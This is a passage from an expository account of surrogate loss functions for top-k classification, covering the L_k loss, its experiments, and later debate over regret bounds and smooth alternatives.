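Fathony and colleagues derived the loss from a game. One player chooses a label distribution to maximise the classification error, subject to matching certain statistics of the training data, and the other chooses predictions to minimise it. Once the first player chooses a distribution q, the second player's best reply achieves the Bayes risk at q. The first player therefore maximises an average score plus a Bayes risk, as in the definition of C. Farnia and Tse found the same loss independently in 2016.

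The 2016 paper also gives some evidence that such a loss is practical to train, at least for k = 1. The loss has 2^n − 1 flat pieces, one for each non-empty set of labels, which could make an exact optimiser very slow. Fathony and colleagues used sorting to find the relevant piece for each example. On a dataset of handwritten digits with 10 classes and 3,823 training examples, their algorithm needed fewer than 0.3% of the more than 3.9 million possible constraints.

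Fathony, Asif and colleagues (2018), in *Consistent Robust Adversarial Prediction for General Multiclass Classification*, extended the approach to other losses, including those for ordered categories and for classification with an option to abstain. Inserting the top-k loss into their general formula would give L_k, but they do not list top-k among their cases. Thilagar and colleagues cite papers in this line of work by Asif and colleagues, Farnia and Tse, Fathony and colleagues, and Duchi and colleagues. Duchi and colleagues give essentially the same conjugate construction, but discuss calibration only for strictly concave Bayes risks, which excludes polyhedral losses.

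*Consistent Structured Prediction with Max-Min Margin Markov Networks* (2020), another closely related paper, concerns predictions with many interrelated parts. It describes the optimal scores of its loss in the same way, as weighted averages of one vector per optimal prediction, plus the directions that become free when some probabilities are zero. The general idea was therefore well established by 2022. The 2022 paper added the explicit formula for top-k, the proof for the usual link, and the recognition that this settled the conjecture.

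### Two small experiments

Thilagar and colleagues compared L_k with L2, L3 and L4 in two experiments with five labels and k = 3, and plotted the results.

In the first experiment, which involved no training, the four researchers drew 1,000 random label distributions from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters (α, α, 1, 1, 1) for each of several values of α between 1/8 and 8. A larger α puts more of the probability on the first two labels and less on the other three. For each label distribution, the researchers found the optimal scores under each loss and calculated the top-3 loss of the resulting prediction.

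L_k had zero regret throughout, as the theorem guarantees. Of the other three losses, L2 had the most regret and L4 the least, which fits the earlier finding that L4 predicts the right labels wherever L2 does. Their regret was highest at intermediate values of α, where the labels have more similar probabilities. The amount of regret also depends on how the labels are numbered, since the link broke ties lexicographically and α controls the probabilities of labels 1 and 2.

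In the second experiment, the researchers trained linear models on data scattered around p = (0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.20, 0.35). They sampled 10,000 label distributions, drew one label from each, and gave the model the distribution as input. They trained for 200 epochs with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.01 and tested on 1,000 samples.

When the distributions were concentrated near p, L_k had a clearly lower top-3 loss than the others. At p itself, L2, L3 and L4 all single out label 5 and leave the other four tied, so the prediction may omit label 4. L_k can give labels 4 and 5 a score of 1 and the others 1/3 each, which secures both places. However, there is little to gain at this point. Leaving out label 4 raises the miss probability only from 0.30 to 0.35, and a miss rate of about 0.3 measured on 1,000 samples has a standard error of roughly 0.015. (Testing all the losses on the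 same samples makes the comparison between them somewhat more precise.)

When the distributions were more spread out, L_k did worse than the inconsistent losses. Thilagar and colleagues suggest that its gradients may be too shallow. In the four-label example, moving from the wrong pair (1, 0, 1, 0) to the right pair (1, 1, 0, 0) lowers the expected loss by only 0.05, so the slope between them would be gentle.

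The poor result may also come from using a linear model. The optimal scores for L_k jump from 0 to 1 when a label enters the top three, and a linear function of the probabilities can't reproduce that jump. A perfect linear classifier exists for this data, since the model could copy the input probabilities to the scores, but consistency doesn't guarantee that minimising L_k within a restricted class of models will find it. Training a more flexible model on the same data would help distinguish between the two explanations.

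The second experiment therefore shows that L_k can outperform the older losses where they are known to fail, but that its consistency doesn't guarantee better results elsewhere. Neither experiment used real images or compared L_k with cross-entropy, the usual choice in practice. Thilagar and colleagues called their experiments "limited" and left a practical comparison with other losses to future work.

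## How later research received the result, 2022 to 2026

Finocchiaro and colleagues posted a full account of the embedding framework in June 2022 and published the journal version in February 2024. The account presents top-k as one of four worked applications, alongside classification with an abstain option, joint yes-or-no predictions and a multiclass hinge loss. Finocchiaro and colleagues call the existence of L_k "unsurprising" because the framework gives a consistent polyhedral loss for every discrete target.

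The same account uses top-k to show how to check a proposed link. The framework determines which predictions are allowed at each score vector, and the link is calibrated if its prediction is always one of them. Taking the k highest scores passes this test. In general, though, the account advises researchers to consider using the link that the construction produces instead of a familiar one.

### The charge that polyhedral losses are impractical

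The main criticism came from a group that favours smooth losses. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Top-k Classification and Cardinality-Aware Prediction*, wrote that the 2022 paper's polyhedral losses "cannot be efficiently computed and optimized". Cortes, Mao and colleagues repeated the criticism in *Cardinality-Aware Set Prediction and Top-k Classification*, at the NeurIPS conference later that year. Both papers make the claim in the introduction without arguing for it, and neither addresses it again in its theory or main experiments.

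If the remark is about computation, it is wrong for L_k, which needs only a sort and a running sum. A final network layer that turns 2,048 features into 1,000 scores already performs about two million multiplications, so sorting those scores adds little computation. The remark also groups L_k with non-convex losses such as ψ5, which really are hard to minimise.

The claim about optimisation is more plausible. L_k has creases where its gradient jumps, and it did worse than the inconsistent losses in part of its authors' test. For convex problems, standard results guarantee that the error after T gradient steps is at most proportional to 1/√T for a loss with creases and 1/T for a smooth one. But these guarantees apply to the surrogate loss, and the aim is a low top-k loss.

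The experiments in the two 2024 papers don't settle the matter, because they train the classifier only with cross-entropy (called logistic loss in the papers). They compare fixed-size predictions with predictions whose size varies by input. A second model chooses the number of labels from a short list, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, to minimise the probability of a miss plus λ times a penalty that grows with the number of labels. On the image datasets CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the variable-size predictions reached 98% accuracy with about half as many labels on average as the fixed-size ones. On ImageNet they reached 95% with about two-thirds as many.

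This does offer another way to pursue Thilagar and colleagues' suggestion that a search engine might sometimes return fewer results. It lets the user set the penalty for a longer list, which L4 doesn't. In the earlier case of a hundred equally likely pages, L4's target gives an empty list. If λ is 0.01, the penalty is λ times the logarithm of the list's length, and the options are 1, 2, 4 and 8 results, then eight results are best. Their total is 0.94, from a 0.92 chance of missing the right page plus a penalty of 0.02, compared with 0.99 for one result.

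### Square-root and linear bounds

Mao and colleagues base their positive case for smooth losses on bounds that apply before training has reached the minimum. They prove that if the model class contains the best possible scores and training has brought cross-entropy to within ε of its minimum, the excess top-k loss is at most about k√(2ε) when ε is small. With k = 5 and ε = 0.0002, the bound is about 0.1.

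Their proof compares the i-th predicted label with the i-th most likely one, for each i up to k, and adds up the k differences. A shorter argument removes the factor k. The excess cross-entropy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label distribution and the model's, and Pinsker's inequality limits the total absolute difference between the two to √(2ε). For the model to prefer a wrong set, its probabilities must be off in total by at least the difference in true probability between the best set and the wrong one. That difference is the excess top-k loss, which is therefore at most √(2ε), or 0.02 in the example.

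The square root is unavoidable for cross-entropy. For example, suppose two labels have probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, k = 1, and a model scores them equally. Its excess cross-entropy is only 0.0002, but if the tie is broken in favor of the less likely label, its excess error is 0.02. Near a tie, a smooth loss is almost flat around its minimum, so a small excess loss can come with a much larger excess error.

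In *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses* (2021), Frongillo and Waggoner proved that for any calibrated polyhedral loss, the target regret is at most a constant times the surrogate regret. Every calibrated loss has such a constant for each label distribution, but the constant may grow without limit as the distribution approaches a tie. A polyhedral loss has only finitely many sets of optimal scores, which divide the label distributions into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within a region, both regrets are linear in the distribution when the scores are fixed, so the largest constant among the regions' corners works for every distribution.

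In the later account, Finocchiaro and colleagues break the constant into three parts: the largest gap between target losses, times a number that is large when the surrogate rises slowly away from its minimum, divided by the link's safety distance. For L_k there is a more direct route. Its first term can also be written as

C(u) = min over z of { max over i of (u_i + 1 − z_i) }

where z gives each label a share between 0 and 1, and the shares add up to k. For the earlier scores 1, 0.8, 0.5 and −0.3 with k = 2, the shares 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0 give C(u) = 1.1, as before. Since no score u_i exceeds z_i + C(u) − 1, the excess of L_k is at least σ_k(p) − Σ p_i z_i, which is how far the fractional set z falls short of the best set.

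The best shares can always follow the order of the scores. Every label among the k highest then has a share of at least 1/(n − k + 1), and every other label has a share of at most k/(k + 1). The fractional set therefore repeats at least a fixed fraction of any mistake in the predicted set, which gives

excess top-k loss ≤ max(n − k + 1, k + 1) × excess L_k

No smaller constant works. For example, when k = 2, p = (0.40, 0.22, 0.22, 0.16) and the scores are (1, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the excess of L_k is 0.02. If the tie-breaking rule picks label 4 as the second label, the excess top-2 loss is 0.06, three times as much.

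With 1,000 labels and k = 5, the constant is 996. An excess of 0.0002 in L_k guarantees only that the excess top-5 loss is below about 0.2, ten times the bound for the same excess in cross-entropy. The linear bound is the smaller of the two only when both excesses are below about 0.000002. However, equal excesses in the two losses don't represent equal progress. In the example with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, tied scores give an excess of 0.0002 in cross-entropy, while tied scores of one half each give an excess of 0.01 in L_k.

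Neither bound accounts for how fast the excess falls. Taking the square root turns the 1/T guarantee for a smooth loss into 1/√T, the same as for a loss with creases. Accelerated methods reach 1/T² on smooth convex problems, which restores the smooth loss's advantage. Cortes and colleagues also combine their bounds with a standard estimate of the error from having only m training examples, which typically shrinks as 1/√m. Halving this error takes four times as much data, and halving its square root takes sixteen times as much. With smooth losses, the error can sometimes shrink faster than this standard rate, so either kind of loss could still do better on a real dataset.

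### Bounds for a particular model class

Mao and colleagues present their bounds as stronger than ordinary consistency because they hold for a specified class of models, such as linear ones. The general bound for cross-entropy is

excess top-k loss + M_k ≤ k · ψ⁻¹(excess cross-entropy + M)

Here each excess is relative to the best model in the class, and ψ(t) is close to t²/2 for small t. M and M_k are the "minimizability gaps" of the two losses. Each gap is the lowest average loss that a single model in the class can achieve, minus the average of the lowest losses achievable when each input may have its own model.

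The theorem requires a class that can produce any scores at any single input. The lowest loss in such a class at one input is the same as with no restriction on the model, so adding the gap to the excess gives the excess over the best of all possible functions. The bound is therefore the ordinary regret bound in another notation, and the linear bound for L_k can take the same form. *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* (Cao, Bao and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the extension from all functions to a particular class as straightforward.

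The bound is weak when the gap is large. Yang and Koyejo had already found data on which some linear model has zero top-k loss, but minimising cross-entropy over linear models gives one with positive top-k loss. Mao and colleagues attribute this failure to a positive gap and expect deep networks to avoid it in practice. However, their own experiments use linear classifiers on features from pre-trained networks. The same concern applies to L_k, which is zero only if the true label ties for the highest score, so a linear model that always ranks the true label second would have positive L_k loss.

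The two 2024 papers also list linear bounds for some other losses, but at least two of these fail when k is 2 or more. One is for the constrained hinge loss, the sum of max(0, 1 + u_i) over the wrong labels, with scores that must add up to zero. This loss is convex and piecewise linear, so a correct bound would have made it another consistent hinge-like loss for top-k. For p = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), its only minimum is at (3, −1, −1, −1), which leaves labels 2, 3 and 4 tied. Under the papers' rule of breaking ties in favour of the highest-numbered label, the prediction for k = 2 is labels 1 and 4. That pair misses the correct label with probability 0.5, while the best pair misses it with probability 0.3, even though the excess surrogate loss is zero.

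The proof assumes that lowering a wrongly placed label's score always reduces the loss, but lowering it below −1 has no effect. This is not a problem for k = 1, because the highest of several scores that add up to zero is never negative. The bound for cross-entropy is unaffected, but the bound for mean absolute error (1 minus the model's probability for the true label) fails for a similar reason. A model can approach the minimum loss by giving nearly all its probability to the most likely label, however it ranks the others.

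### A smooth loss with a linear bound

A linear bound had been one of the main theoretical reasons to prefer a polyhedral loss. Cao and colleagues then constructed a convex, smooth loss with a linear bound for each discrete target. Many researchers had thought smoothness and a linear bound were incompatible, because Frongillo and Waggoner had shown that a loss has at best a square-root bound if it is both smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards by at least a fixed amount) near the boundary between two predictions. The losses Cao and colleagues constructed aren't strongly convex, so the earlier result doesn't apply to them.

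Their construction resembles the one behind L_k. Both start from the negative of the target's Bayes risk, but Cao and colleagues add a strongly convex function, such as negative entropy, before taking the conjugate. They work out ordinary classification as their example. Applying the recipe to top-k with negative entropy gives

L(u, y) = min over z of { log Σ exp(u_i + 1 − z_i) } − u_y

with the same shares z as before. The only difference from L_k is that the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, a smooth stand-in for the maximum, replaces the maximum itself.

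In general, computing the gradient of such a loss means solving a separate minimisation problem for each example. For top-k, the solution is found by subtracting a common threshold from all the scores and clipping the results to between 0 and 1, with the threshold chosen so that the clipped values add up to k. With the scores 1, 0.8, 0.5 and −0.3, the threshold is 0.1. A training step pushes each of the first three scores down with a weight of about 0.27 and the fourth with about 0.18, whereas L_k uses 1/3 for each of the first three and zero for the fourth.

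The linear bound comes from splitting the excess loss into an ordinary smooth loss, which is never negative, and an average of the target regrets of the possible predictions, with weights that depend on the scores. Choosing the prediction with the largest weight gives a bound whose constant is the number of possible predictions, which is about 8 trillion for 5 labels out of 1,000. Cao and colleagues reduce the constant to roughly the number of labels by showing that the weights can always be chosen so that only a small set of predictions has nonzero weight. For top-k, the average regret is again σ_k(p) − Σ p_i z_i, so the argument about shares applies unchanged. The usual link therefore works, with the same constant as for L_k.

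The optimal scores still differ. The table shows them for k = 2 and p = (0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15), shifted so that the last score is zero.

| Loss | Optimal scores | Smooth | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (0.98, 0.51, 0.29, 0) | yes | no |
| L_k | (1, 1, 0, 0) | no | yes |
| Top-k version of Cao and colleagues' loss | (1.98, 1.51, 0.29, 0) | yes | yes |

Compared with cross-entropy, the new loss raises the scores of the top two labels by 1, which separates them clearly from the rest. Subtracting the shares and applying softmax recovers the label probabilities. In 2018 Ramaswamy and colleagues had conjectured that no loss could provide both a linear bound and these probabilities.

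The one remaining theoretical difference between L_k and the new smooth loss is that L_k's optimal scores need only identify the correct set, while the smooth loss requires the model to learn every label's probability. The regret bounds don't establish whether this makes L_k easier to learn from limited data.
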